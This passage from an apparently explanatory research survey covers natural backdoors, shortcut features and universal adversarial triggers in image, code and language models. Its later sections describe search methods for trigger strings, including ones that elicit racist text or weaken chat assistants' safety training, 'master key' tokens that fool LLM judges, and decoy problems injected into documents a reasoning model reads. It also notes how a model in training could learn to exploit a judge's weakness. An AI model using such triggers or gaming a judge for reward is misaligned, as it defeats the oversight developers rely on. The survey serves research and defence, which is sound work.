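They called a word biased if $z$ was above 3. Every trigger they examined for code search and description contained at least one biased word, and removing that word weakened the trigger much more than removing another. For example, the trigger `align_FN_loads_sam_filename` lifted code to 30.99% of the way down the results, but only to 40.86% without `filename`. Yet the five most biased words worked only slightly better as triggers than randomly chosen ones, so a strong correlation in the data isn't enough by itself to make a word an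 effective trigger.

The trigger that makes code rank higher for queries containing "file" includes `filename`, the trigger for "data" includes `data`, and the trigger for a description with "close" includes `Close`. These are sensible clues, since code with a variable called `filename` very often deals with files. The model makes a mistake when it gives the name too much weight and the code itself too little. Chen and colleagues accept that the line between a legitimate clue and a backdoor is not always clear, and their triggers are close to that line, much like words of praise in a film review.

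They also changed seven training settings one at a time, and the triggers for CodeBERT's defect detection still worked about 40% of the time. From this they conclude that the training procedure hardly matters and that biased data is the primary cause. But they counted biased words for code search and description, not for defect detection, where they varied the training settings and where the natural triggers are strongest. It is therefore still unclear what makes those strong triggers work.

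### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about images comes from differences in patch size. Patches covering a few percent of the image worked well in both TrojAI's clean models and those of Tao and colleagues. TrojAI's researchers drew their conclusion from smaller patches because the planted polygons were small, while Tao and colleagues based their size limits on larger planted attacks.

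The models also differed, because TrojAI had trained some of its Round 11 models on adversarial examples, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet models trained this way and found that patches still worked more than 70% of the time if the training had been mild. After the strongest training, no working patch stayed within the size limit, but accuracy on ordinary photos fell from 75.80% to 56.13%. The artificial pictures may also have helped, because a program that puts every sign on random scenery leaves fewer accidental correlations between background and label than a collection of real photos does. If Tao and colleagues are right about the data, clean models trained on such pictures should have weaker natural backdoors. TrojAI's results are consistent with that prediction, though the study was not designed to test it.

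Applying the same threshold to every study would not remove the disagreement. If a trigger had to work at least 80% of the time to count, many of the image and text classifiers in the study by Tao and colleagues would still have natural backdoors. The small patches on traffic signs would not count, and none of the code models with a reported success rate would have a natural backdoor. The choice of threshold does explain how Chen and colleagues can call natural backdoors prevalent when most of their triggers usually fail.

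The low rates for code have more to do with the task. A film-review model chooses between two answers, and a word with positive or negative connotations can switch its answer. To change a description of code, a trigger that is only a variable name has to make the model write one particular word out of a very large vocabulary. A success rate of 10% may be far above chance on that task. A better search might raise these figures, but the improved search by Chen and colleagues found triggers that were more varied and only slightly stronger. In defect detection on CodeBERT, the average success rate rose from 20.86% to 22.03%.

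### Large language models

None of these experiments measures how common natural backdoors are in the large language models used as assistants today. TrojAI's researchers also found very few studies of natural trojans in such models. The largest model that Chen and colleagues searched directly has 1.3 billion weights, which is very small by current standards. They tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model whose weights are not public, indirectly. They trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5's descriptions of Java code, searched the small model for triggers, and tried those triggers on GPT-3.5. They did this for four target words. The trigger for one word worked on GPT-3.5 in 12% of cases, and the triggers for two others did not work on it. For the fourth word, the search found no trigger that worked even on the small model.

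This result doesn't reveal much about GPT-3.5 itself. A trigger found in an imitation can fail on the original because the original has no such weakness, or because the imitation didn't copy the original's weakness. Tao and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied training data might reduce natural backdoors, but they did not test this. Today's language models learn from far more text than any model in these studies. Natural backdoors are also harder to define in a model that writes freely. For a classifier, the target is one of a few wrong labels. An assistant can answer the same question well in many ways, so a researcher would first have to decide which changes in its answer are mistakes and which are reasonable responses to the added words.

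## Shortcut features that work as triggers

In route B of the yellow-square example, every label is correct, yet the classifier learns to answer "dog" when a photo contains a yellow tag. A simplified classifier shows how this happens. Suppose it only has to tell dogs from cats and uses two features: $u$, a number for how dog-like the animal's shape is, and $t$, which is 1 if the photo contains a tag and 0 otherwise. It adds them into a score $s$ and converts the score into a probability $p$ of "dog":

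$$s = b + w_u u + w_t t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and the weights $w_u$ and $w_t$ determine how much each feature counts. Let the label $y$ be 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. With the usual loss, a small increase in $w_t$ changes the total loss at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_t} = \sum_{i:\, t_i = 1} (p_i - y_i)$$

The sum covers only the tagged photos. All 100 of them show dogs, so $y$ is always 1, $p$ is always a little below 1, and every term is negative. Raising the weight of the tag always lowers the loss, so training keeps raising it until training ends or a penalty on large weights stops it. A tagged cat would add a positive term and push the weight back down, but the collection has none. With 100 tagged cats as well, the sum would reach zero only when the model gave tagged photos an average dog probability of 50%. The tag would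 then be useless for telling the animals apart, and the model would have to rely on shape.

The formula may also explain why models ignore some correlations. If a tagged dog's shape already gives a probability of 0.999, the photo contributes only −0.001 and the tag's weight hardly changes. If the dog is half hidden and its shape gives 0.6, the photo contributes −0.4. A model is therefore more likely to learn a shortcut when the real evidence is hard to use. The formula doesn't apply exactly to neural networks, which build their own features and have far more weights, but the same pressure acts on them.

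### From shortcut to trigger

Many shortcuts are useless to an attacker. To use one as a trigger, the attacker must be able to add the feature to an input without changing the right answer. The feature must also push the model towards one particular label strongly enough to outweigh the real evidence. In the simplified classifier, adding a tag to a cat with a score of −3 changes the model's answer to "dog" only if the tag's weight is above 3. The training photos don't determine whether it is, because none of them shows a tagged cat.

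TrojAI's researchers describe a hypothetical classifier used in intelligence work to sort aerial images by type of facility. Schools often have a soccer field nearby and military bases seldom do, so the model learns to associate soccer fields with schools. It may then misclassify a base with a soccer field as a school. Usually this is just an error, but an adversary who knew about the association could build a soccer field on a base to hide the base from the classifier.

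The soccer field would be an expensive trigger to build, but it meets two of the requirements, because a base with a soccer field is still a base and the field points to one label. Whether the field would outweigh hangars and barracks depends on the model. The field is also a sensible clue, like the name `filename` in code.

### Looking for shortcuts in a model's errors

The same researchers proposed a way to find such features without building anything. Let $M$ be 1 when the model makes an error and 0 when it doesn't, let $Z$ be an attribute of the image such as cloud cover, and let $y$ now be the true class. The average causal effect of changing the attribute from $z'$ to $z$ is

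$$\text{ACE}(z' \to z \mid y) = \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(Z = z),\, Y = y] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(Z = z'),\, Y = y]$$

The notation $do(Z = z)$ means setting the attribute to $z$ and leaving everything else unchanged. The true class stays fixed, so a change in the error rate can't come from a change in the right answer.

Nobody can change the cloud cover in an existing satellite image and keep everything else the same. The researchers therefore compare images that already differ in an attribute such as cloud cover, replacing the intervention $do(Z = z)$ with the condition $Z = z$. This gives the causal effect only if the attributes are independent of the class and of one another, which the researchers call a strong assumption.

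They then check whether the difference could be chance. Let $p$ be the error rate in the $n$ images with the attribute, $p'$ the rate in the $n'$ images without it, and $p^{*}$ the rate in both groups together. The test score is

$$z\text{-score} = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^{*}(1 - p^{*})\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Suppose a model makes 60 errors on 200 images of bases with a soccer field and 80 errors on 800 images of bases without one. The error rates are 0.30 and 0.10, and the combined rate is 140 out of 1,000, or 0.14. Dividing the difference of 0.20 by its standard error, about 0.0274, gives a score of about 7.3. If the field made no difference, scores beyond 2 in either direction would occur only about 5% of the time, so chance is a very poor explanation.

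The score depends on both the size of the effect and the amount of data. With ten times as many images and the same two error rates, it would be about 23, but the soccer field would be no more useful to an attacker. Someone choosing a trigger would care more about the difference of 0.20.

TrojAI's researchers applied the test to Functional Map of the World, a collection of more than a million satellite images in about 60 classes. They trained a vision transformer on it to 67% accuracy and examined four attributes recorded with the images: geographical zone, cloud cover, month and hour of day. For each attribute, they tried many ways of dividing the images into two groups and kept the one with the most extreme score. For the class "military facility", comparing images taken from 8:00 to 9:00 with those from the rest of the day gave a score of −14.3, and separating out a band of five geographical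 zones gave −15.5.

Trying up to 288 time windows and keeping the best inflates the score, but not enough to produce −14.3 by luck. The minus sign matters more. For the geographical zones, the researchers say it means fewer errors inside the band. If the sign has the same meaning for the hour, the model recognises bases better between 8:00 and 9:00, and the "vulnerable" images are those from the other 23 hours. That is a real difference in accuracy, but it looks nothing like a rare cue that switches the model's answer.

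The independence assumption is also doubtful. The five zones run from 30 to 60 degrees east, a band that includes much of the Middle East and East Africa. Many imaging satellites pass over a place at roughly the same local time, often in the late morning. If the recorded hours are in universal time, images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 would come largely from the western part of that band. The two results could then both reflect the same geographical effect, and changing the hour alone might make no difference.

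The researchers altered no images, so they show only a correlation between attributes and errors. Their measure counts every kind of error, so it can't separate a feature that always produces "school" from one that produces many different wrong answers. The owner of a base also can't move it to another longitude or choose when a satellite passes. An adversary could build a soccer field, but the researchers didn't test soccer fields.

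### Removing the feature and keeping the right answer

Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone is easier with text. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this to test which of the features that correlate with a label in the data a trained model actually relies on. It works mainly with MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for which a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, probably because negating a sentence is an easy way to write one that contradicts it.

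To find such patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava showed a language model 5,000 training examples without their labels. The model proposed surface patterns and wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. They kept the patterns that were clearly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part, then selected ten of them.

They then looked at texts in which a pattern points to the wrong answer, such as a pair with "never" that isn't a contradiction. They used the same kind of two-proportion test as TrojAI's researchers to check whether the model chose the associated label more often on these texts than on texts without the pattern. A higher rate could still reflect something else the texts have in common, so for patterns that passed, they had GPT-4o remove the pattern from texts with as few changes as possible while keeping the correct label.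 A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the label. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

A pattern counted as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. By this standard, BERT, an older language model trained on the sentence pairs, used nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, used six. The results held across three training runs of each model. BERT relied on three patterns linked to contradiction that had no clear effect on RoBERTa, so different models can learn different shortcuts from the same data.

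One pattern pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It had an odds ratio of 10.01, yet neither model passed the test for using it. This fits Chen and colleagues' result for biased words in code.

A positive result in this test does not show that a pattern works as a trigger. If removing a pattern lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 95% to 90%, the model counts as using it, even though its answer stays the same. When several patterns occurred in one text, the rewrite usually removed them all, so the measured drop can overstate the effect of any one of them. The rewrites also remove patterns while keeping the evidence, so they don't test whether adding a pattern can override the evidence, which is what an attacker needs.

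That difference can also hide a trigger. In two collections of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found 13 word patterns that were strongly associated with a rating and common enough to test, and BERT appeared to use none of them. They had expected this because the task measures praise and blame, but a model that rates reviews ought to depend on words that express them. The null result probably comes from the rewriting. A rewrite of a favourable review has to keep it favourable, so it may replace one word of praise with another or leave plenty of praise elsewhere, and the model's answer would not change. The pattern with "always" and "never" may have failed for a similar reason, since many pairs that contain it really are contradictions. A search can still find words that flip a review model's answer, as the "tomatoes" trigger did.

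The results on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, come closer to something an attacker could use. Six of the ten patterns contained words for demographic groups. Anyone can type such a word, and mentioning a group doesn't make a comment toxic. Rewrites that removed all ten patterns together showed that both models relied on them.

BERT classified 92.59% of the comments correctly overall, but only 58.97% in the worst of 16 groups, each of which combined one label with one demographic identity. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained just the last layer on data in which they had balanced the labels against the patterns, accuracy in the worst group rose to 71.84%. This improvement is to be expected from the simplified classifier, because harmless comments that mention a demographic group serve the same purpose as photos of tagged cats. RoBERTa used fewer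 shortcuts than BERT on the sentence pairs, but its worst-group accuracy on the comments before retraining was lower, at 55.66%. A model that uses fewer shortcuts than another on one task may therefore be just as prone to them on a different task.

### Building a trigger from the data alone

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) had already shown, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, that a harmful shortcut feature alone can be enough for an image classifier to predict the associated class. They searched for such features in ImageNet by analysing a classifier's internal representations of the photos and visualising the main components. They also published Spurious ImageNet, a set of test images for measuring how far any ImageNet classifier relies on these features.

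The model gives the label when the feature is present and the object is absent, which is stronger evidence than a correlation with errors. But it doesn't show that the feature can outweigh evidence for another label, as a trigger on a photo of a cat must, because a photo with no object from the class may contain little evidence for any other label.

Neuhaus and colleagues used a trained network to find the features. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) asked whether the dataset alone is enough to construct a change that pushes models towards a chosen label. Attackers had generally found universal perturbations, some of which also work on other models, by optimising against a model or measuring its responses. Mandal and colleagues instead start from the statistics of the images in each class, and call the resulting changes statistical adversaries.

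Each of these changes is a direction, which in this context means a fixed pattern $v$ of pixel values. Anyone can add it to a photo $x$ at a chosen strength $\epsilon$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon v$$

A very simple way to get such a pattern would be to average all the photos of one class and subtract the average of all the others. Mandal and colleagues searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard links that could have arisen by chance. These controls are essential in a collection with 1,000 classes. Someone who checked 100 meaningless patterns against every class would make 100,000 comparisons, and about 1,000 of them would pass a test with a 1% false positive rate.

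Mandal and colleagues then tested the patterns on trained models and found that they changed the predictions directly and predictably. The effects were more targeted than those of generic corruptions such as blur or random noise, which make a model less accurate without steering it towards a chosen label. The patterns also worked across different model architectures.

The transfer between models strengthens the case that the data is responsible. The triggers that Tao and colleagues tested also transferred, but they came from a search of the models, which could have exploited a weakness that the networks share for other reasons. A pattern taken from the dataset, without any optimisation against a model, can't have been fitted to such a weakness, although its effect still depends on how networks process images. An attacker who knows which public dataset a company used might therefore be able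 to prepare a trigger without a copy of the company's model.

It is less clear how well such a trigger would work. According to a summary posted on the document-sharing site DocShare, the effects in the paper by Mandal and colleagues are more false positives for the target label, a higher rank for it and entry into the model's top few answers, "rather than consistent top-1 takeover". If a pattern moves "tennis ball" from fortieth place to fourth on a photo of a truck, it has clearly influenced the model, but the photo adds nothing to the attack success rate because "tennis ball" still isn't the model's top answer. By that description, most of these signals are too weak to count as natural backdoors by a demanding standard, and the paper's phrase "backdoor-like" suits them better.

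A pattern can correlate with a label without being spurious. Photos of tennis balls share yellow-green fuzz because tennis balls look like that. Khaddaj and colleagues use this ImageNet class as an example of a natural backdoor, since a small change to a photo can make a model answer "tennis ball". Statistical controls can remove coincidences, but they can't distinguish the ball's appearance from incidental patterns in how people photographed it, so someone has to examine each pattern and decide whether it is part of the object's appearance.

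## Universal adversarial patches, perturbations and phrases

Mandal and colleagues built their patterns from a dataset, but most triggers that work on almost any input come from a search on a trained model, as in route C of the yellow-square example.

### One change for many inputs

Szegedy and colleagues fitted each change to a single photo. A universal attack looks instead for one change $v$ that lowers the average loss for a target label $y_t$ over $n$ photos:

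$$v = \arg\min_{\|v\| \le \xi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i + v),\, y_t\big)$$

The limit $\xi$ keeps the change small. This search is harder than one for a single photo, because a change that raises the probability of "dog" for one cat may lower it for another.

An attacker must compute an ordinary adversarial example separately for every input, usually with a copy of the model at hand. An attacker can compute a universal change in advance and pass it on to people who know nothing about the model. Planted triggers work in the same way. The mathematics is also the same, since the average in the formula is the one that Tao and colleagues limit in their definition of a backdoor vulnerability. A universal change that makes the model give most photos the same label, without changing the photos' correct labels, is a natural backdoor by their definition and differs from a trojan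 only in how the model acquired the response.

### Faint patterns and a toaster sticker

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set themselves an easier goal than a backdoor. Their pattern $v$ only had to change the model's answer on most photos, no matter to which label:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad P\big(f(x+v) \ne f(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $f(x)$ is the label the model assigns, $\|v\|_p$ measures the size of the pattern, and $1-\delta$ is the share of photos whose label must change.

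The program starts with a blank pattern and takes the photos one at a time. If the pattern doesn't already change a photo's label, the program computes the smallest extra change that would, and adds it to the pattern. Whenever the pattern exceeds the size limit, the program shrinks it to fit. It keeps going through the photos until the pattern changes the label of a large enough share of them.

The search used 10,000 ImageNet photos and let no pixel value change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, so people could hardly see the change. On the 50,000 validation photos, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the answers, depending on which of six networks was tested. In a separate comparison on one network, a universal pattern changed 85% of the answers, while random noise of the same size changed 10%.

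To explain why a single pattern can change a classifier's answers on many photos, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied ordinary adversarial examples. For each of many photos, they computed the smallest change that alters the answer. Most of these changes lay close to a small set of shared directions, and a random mixture of the 100 main ones changed 38% of answers on new photos. If the changes had pointed in unrelated directions, no single pattern could have done much better than random noise. Adversarial examples are therefore less specific to individual photos than their definition suggests.

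These patterns had no target label, but in the network the researchers studied most closely, the wrong answers were concentrated on a few "dominant labels". The researchers also trained one network further on photos with such patterns. A new search then found a pattern that worked 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%, and a second round of training gave no further improvement. Testing a retrained model therefore requires a new search, not just the old triggers.

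Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on invisibility and chose the target label $\hat{y}$ in advance. Their patch $p$ covers part of the photo, and the search solves

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

The function $A$ applies a transformation $t$, such as rotation or resizing, to the patch and pastes it onto photo $x$ at place $l$. The search averages over random photos, places and transformations so that the patch doesn't depend on one background or angle. In a demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photo of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch also on the table, it classified the photo as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

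Brown and colleagues also fitted a patch to four networks at once and tried it on a fifth. For comparison, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which worked much less well than the optimised patches. They believe the patches work because each ImageNet photo has only one label, even if it shows several objects. A network therefore has to learn which object is the most conspicuous, and optimising a patch produces something more conspicuous than any real object. If they are right, the weakness comes from the task, and other networks trained with the same kind of labels should share it. The patch worked to some extent on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

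Tao and colleagues used nearly the same search to find natural patches in downloaded models. They mainly added the comparison with planted triggers.

### Trigger words that match the training data

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng et al., 2019) applied the method to text. A program can't change a word slightly, the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. But the model represents each word as a list of numbers called its embedding, and the program can compute how changing those numbers would affect the loss.

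The search places a starting trigger such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the word in position $i$, and $\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$ the average rate at which the loss for the target label changes with each of its numbers. The program then looks through the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ for the replacement

$$\arg\min_{e' \in \mathcal{V}} \;(e' - e_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$$

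The product estimates how much the loss would change if the word with embedding $e'$ replaced the current one. It is quick to compute, so the program can score every word in the vocabulary without running the model on each. The program then tests the most promising words, keeps the trigger with the lowest actual loss and repeats the process with new texts.

Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger against a film-review model, excluding words that express praise or blame. This ruled out triggers like "compelling refreshing refreshing", which themselves express praise. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the start of favourable reviews reduced the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

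Causes are easier to infer from the results on SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. The search could add only one word before the second sentence. Of the pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, a model classified 99.43% as contradictions when the added word was "nobody".

Wallace and colleagues then compared the trigger words with the training data. For a word $w$ and a label $l$, they computed the pointwise mutual information:

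$$\text{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

The fraction is how many times as often the word and the label occur together as they would if unrelated. If a third of all pairs are contradictions, a word that appears only in contradictions occurs with that label three times as often as chance would predict, so its PMI is $\log 3$. "Nobody" ranked highest by this measure, and the other trigger words also ranked high for the labels they produced.

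Wallace and colleagues also took the words most strongly linked to contradiction in the data and used them as triggers without any search. The model's accuracy on the pairs where the word "nobody" had fooled it fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". Ravuru and Srivastava's study lacked this test. One of their patterns for MNLI, "never", is also one of Wallace and colleagues' triggers, and it cut accuracy on these pairs to about 1% or less in three models.

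A word like "nobody" is an adversarial example because a search on a finished model found it, a shortcut feature because the labels in the training data explain its effect, and a natural backdoor because it works on almost every input of the victim class in a model that no one tampered with. "Tv" is an even better example because it negates nothing. A reader may take "nobody" in front of a sentence as a clumsy negation, in which case "contradiction" is not clearly a mistake.

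Some shortcuts can't be exploited with a universal trigger. The search nearly always failed to change the label of other pairs to "follows from the first sentence". Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models choose this label when the two sentences share many words. A fixed word can't increase that overlap in every pair.

Counts of single words don't explain the triggers for SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. Models trained on it answer questions about a paragraph by picking out part of its text. Wallace and colleagues added a short string that contained an answer of their choice, and one such string made a model give that answer to 48.3% of "who" questions. But when they built strings from the words that most often surround real answers, the best one did only slightly better than the answer alone.

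The data may still be indirectly responsible. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, their triggers worked 100% of the time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96.0% for "why". The model seems to select text of the right type, such as a name for "who", and to rely too little on the rest of the question. This is also a shortcut, but it is a rule rather than a word, so it doesn't show up in a table of word counts.

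Strings like "zoning tapping fiennes" are easy to filter out because no one writes that way. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) showed that a search can also produce triggers that work and look natural to people, so odd wording is not a reliable sign that a phrase came from a search. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also seeks natural-looking triggers, for models that judge opinions, and retrains the models to resist them.

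### Features or bugs

The SNLI triggers exploit patterns in the data that people can read. Whether the faint noise in an adversarial photo does something similar is a matter of dispute. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it often does. They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

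$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Suppose the first average is 0.3 for some texture, but an invisible change can lower it by 1, to −0.7. The texture is useful for classifying ordinary photos, so a model trained on them will tend to use it, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature non-robust.

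To test the idea, they changed each CIFAR-10 photo invisibly until a trained classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the photo to match. To a person, the photos look entirely mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships marked as frogs. They trained a new classifier on these photos and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels.

With randomly chosen wrong labels, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Some of this may come from visible features that the changes strengthened slightly. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in the random version. A second version by Ilyas and colleagues avoids this problem by giving all photos of one class the same wrong label. A classifier that learned from visible shapes would then get ordinary photos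 wrong, because it had learned the wrong name for every shape. The classifier trained on this version was still right 43.7% of the time, so the invisible changes must contain information that also helps with unaltered photos.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that other adversarial examples contain no such information. He searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten similar ones. His attack fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as a standard attack. It fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his changes, the new classifier was right on 2.5% of ordinary photos, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack in the same set-up.

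Nakkiran also constructed a task without fragile features. A network has to tell nearly white images from nearly black ones, but 10% of the training labels are wrong. Pixel values are near $+1$ or $-1$, so a sensible classifier would tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The weakness thus came from memorising errors rather than from anything that white and black images have in common.

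The original researchers accepted this, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the researchers write that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples neither transfer nor teach a new network anything, which fits their view that adversarial examples transfer because of shared features.

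A later objection, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), is that a network cannot learn good general representations of images from the fragile features alone, although it can from ordinary features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both fragile features and bugs as categories, and uses "adversarial bugs" to mean blind spots specific to one set of weights.

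If an adversarial change exploits a feature of the data, it is close to a shortcut. Route C of the yellow-square example is then a version of route B in which the tag is too faint to see, and trojans, shortcuts and adversarial examples differ mainly in who or what put the pattern into the data. A bug is different because no pattern in the data corresponds to it, so deleting photos couldn't remove it, and the next network trained on the same data probably won't have it. A trojan from poisoned data is more like a feature than a bug, because another network trained on the same poisoned photos would probably learn it too.

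The effect of a universal pattern seems to be partly shared between networks and partly specific to the network it was computed for. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern for the network VGG-19 that changed 77.8% of its answers and between 53.6% and 73.5% of the answers of five other networks. Their pattern for GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of its answers, but only between 39.2% and 46.2% on the other networks. Nakkiran fitted each change to a single photo, so his experiment doesn't show whether one fixed pattern could work on most photos and still be a pure bug.

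He also noticed that the relabelling experiment implies a way to poison data. An attacker who invisibly changed every training photo but left the labels correct could make the trained classifier classify cats as birds and dogs as deer about 43.7% of the time. The same change can serve as an adversarial example against one model and as poison for the next. But poisoning attacks are usually limited to altering around 1% of the training data, far less than this one requires.

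### What adversarial training strengthens

If the three phenomena had a single cause, a treatment for one should help against the others. The usual treatment for adversarial examples is adversarial training, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss after the worst permitted change:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

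Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a model rely more on shortcut features. They tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models on five benchmarks, one of which pastes objects onto backgrounds from other photos, either of the same class or chosen at random. Switching from same-class to random backgrounds cut an ordinary network's accuracy by 9.7% in relative terms, compared with 18.9% for one adversarially trained version.

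Their explanation starts from a model that predicts a number $Y$ as a weighted sum of features $X$. An attacker who can change the features by a total of $\epsilon$ can raise the squared error to

$$\big(|Y - \langle X, \theta\rangle| + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

so training now favours weights with a small size $\|\theta\|_q$. Suppose a background feature is a nearly perfect copy of the real one. A model can put a weight of 1 on the real feature or split it into ½ and ½, with almost the same predictions. If the attacker's limit is on the ordinary length of the change, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the length of the weight vector. That length is 1 without the split and about 0.71 with it, so the model does better by using the background too. If the limit is instead on the largest change to any single feature, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the sum of the weights, which is 1 either way, and the advantage disappears.

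The image models roughly followed this pattern. Nine of the ten models trained against changes of limited length depended more on backgrounds than ordinary models did, compared with only five of the ten trained against changes limited at each pixel. Moayeri and colleagues also found that a shortcut can protect against adversarial examples. They tinted CIFAR-10 photos slightly red or green according to their class. The more closely the tint matched the class, the better the models withstood adversarial attacks, as long as the test photos were tinted the same way.

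Adversarial training can also make planted triggers more effective. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small square sticker on 5% of the training photos, all from the target class, and left the labels alone. The sticker is like the shelter tag in route B, except that someone added it on purpose. After ordinary training, the sticker worked on 64.1% of CIFAR-10 photos and 3.9% of ImageNet photos. After adversarial training, it worked on 99.9% and 65.4%.

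Weng and colleagues reason that adversarial training makes a network rely more on features that small changes can't erase, such as a sticker. The formula for the shelter tag suggests much the same. During adversarial training, the changes weaken the other evidence in a photo, so the probability of the correct label drops and the sticker's weight grows faster.

Neither explanation covers all their results. The success rate of a trigger that only removes the blue from a small area, which they count as fragile, rose from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10. One network with an extra layer for filtering noise had no resistance to adversarial examples, yet the sticker worked on it 99.6% of the time. The trade-off also matters mostly for weak attacks. With false labels and ordinary training, the sticker's success rate was already 100% on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet, which left little room for an increase.

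These experiments distinguish faint adversarial changes from shortcuts and stickers, but they don't distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist changes below a certain size. A yellow square exceeds that size whether an attacker added it or it was already in an animal shelter's photos, and the training may strengthen the model's response to it either way.

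### Judges and reasoning models

Wallace and colleagues also found a universal trigger for open-ended text generation. They searched a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and found a short nonsense string that led it to make explicitly racist statements in 63% of samples. The same string did so in 58% of samples from a version about three times as large. Researchers have since used similar searches to find strings that weaken the effect of safety training in chat assistants across many requests.

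Newer research also looks at language models in narrower jobs, where a mistake is easier to define. One such job is judging whether an answer to a question is right. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports "master key" responses, fixed texts that various judges wrongly accept as correct answers on several collections of questions. As the title suggests, a single token (a word or piece of a word) can be enough. These judges are similar to the classifiers discussed earlier, since they have two possible outputs and a master key moves wrong answers to "correct". Perception stability also holds, because a person would still mark a response without an answer as wrong.

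Developers also use such judges to reward a model during training. If the model happened to produce a master key, the judge would reward it, and the model would learn to produce the key again. The model could thus learn to exploit a natural backdoor in the judge without an attacker or a deliberate search.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* also presents judges retrained to resist the master keys. One of them still graded 95.15% and 86.80% of answers correctly on two public benchmarks, so it wasn't resisting the keys by rejecting every answer. New keys may still work, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for image patterns after retraining.

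*OverThink* (2025) attacks reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer. The attacker hides an unrelated problem in a document that the model will consult, and the model takes longer to answer because it works on that problem too. One version uses the same decoy whatever the user asks, and the paper tests it on nine models with questions from three collections. This decoy is universal in the same sense as a patch, but it is doubtful that it exploits a natural backdoor. Working on a problem that appears in the text is not obviously a mistake, and the final answer may be entirely right, so a definition of triggers based on wrong labels doesn't cover the wasted computation.

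The causes in these models may also differ from those in image classifiers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, connects one weakness to how language models split words into pieces, which is a design choice rather than a correlation in the data. It traces another to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the given answer, which it says larger models do more. If the survey is right, the larger and more varied training data that Tao and colleagues suggested as a remedy would not be enough for judges, because part of their weakness grows with the model's ability.

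## Whether a planted trigger can be told from a feature of the data

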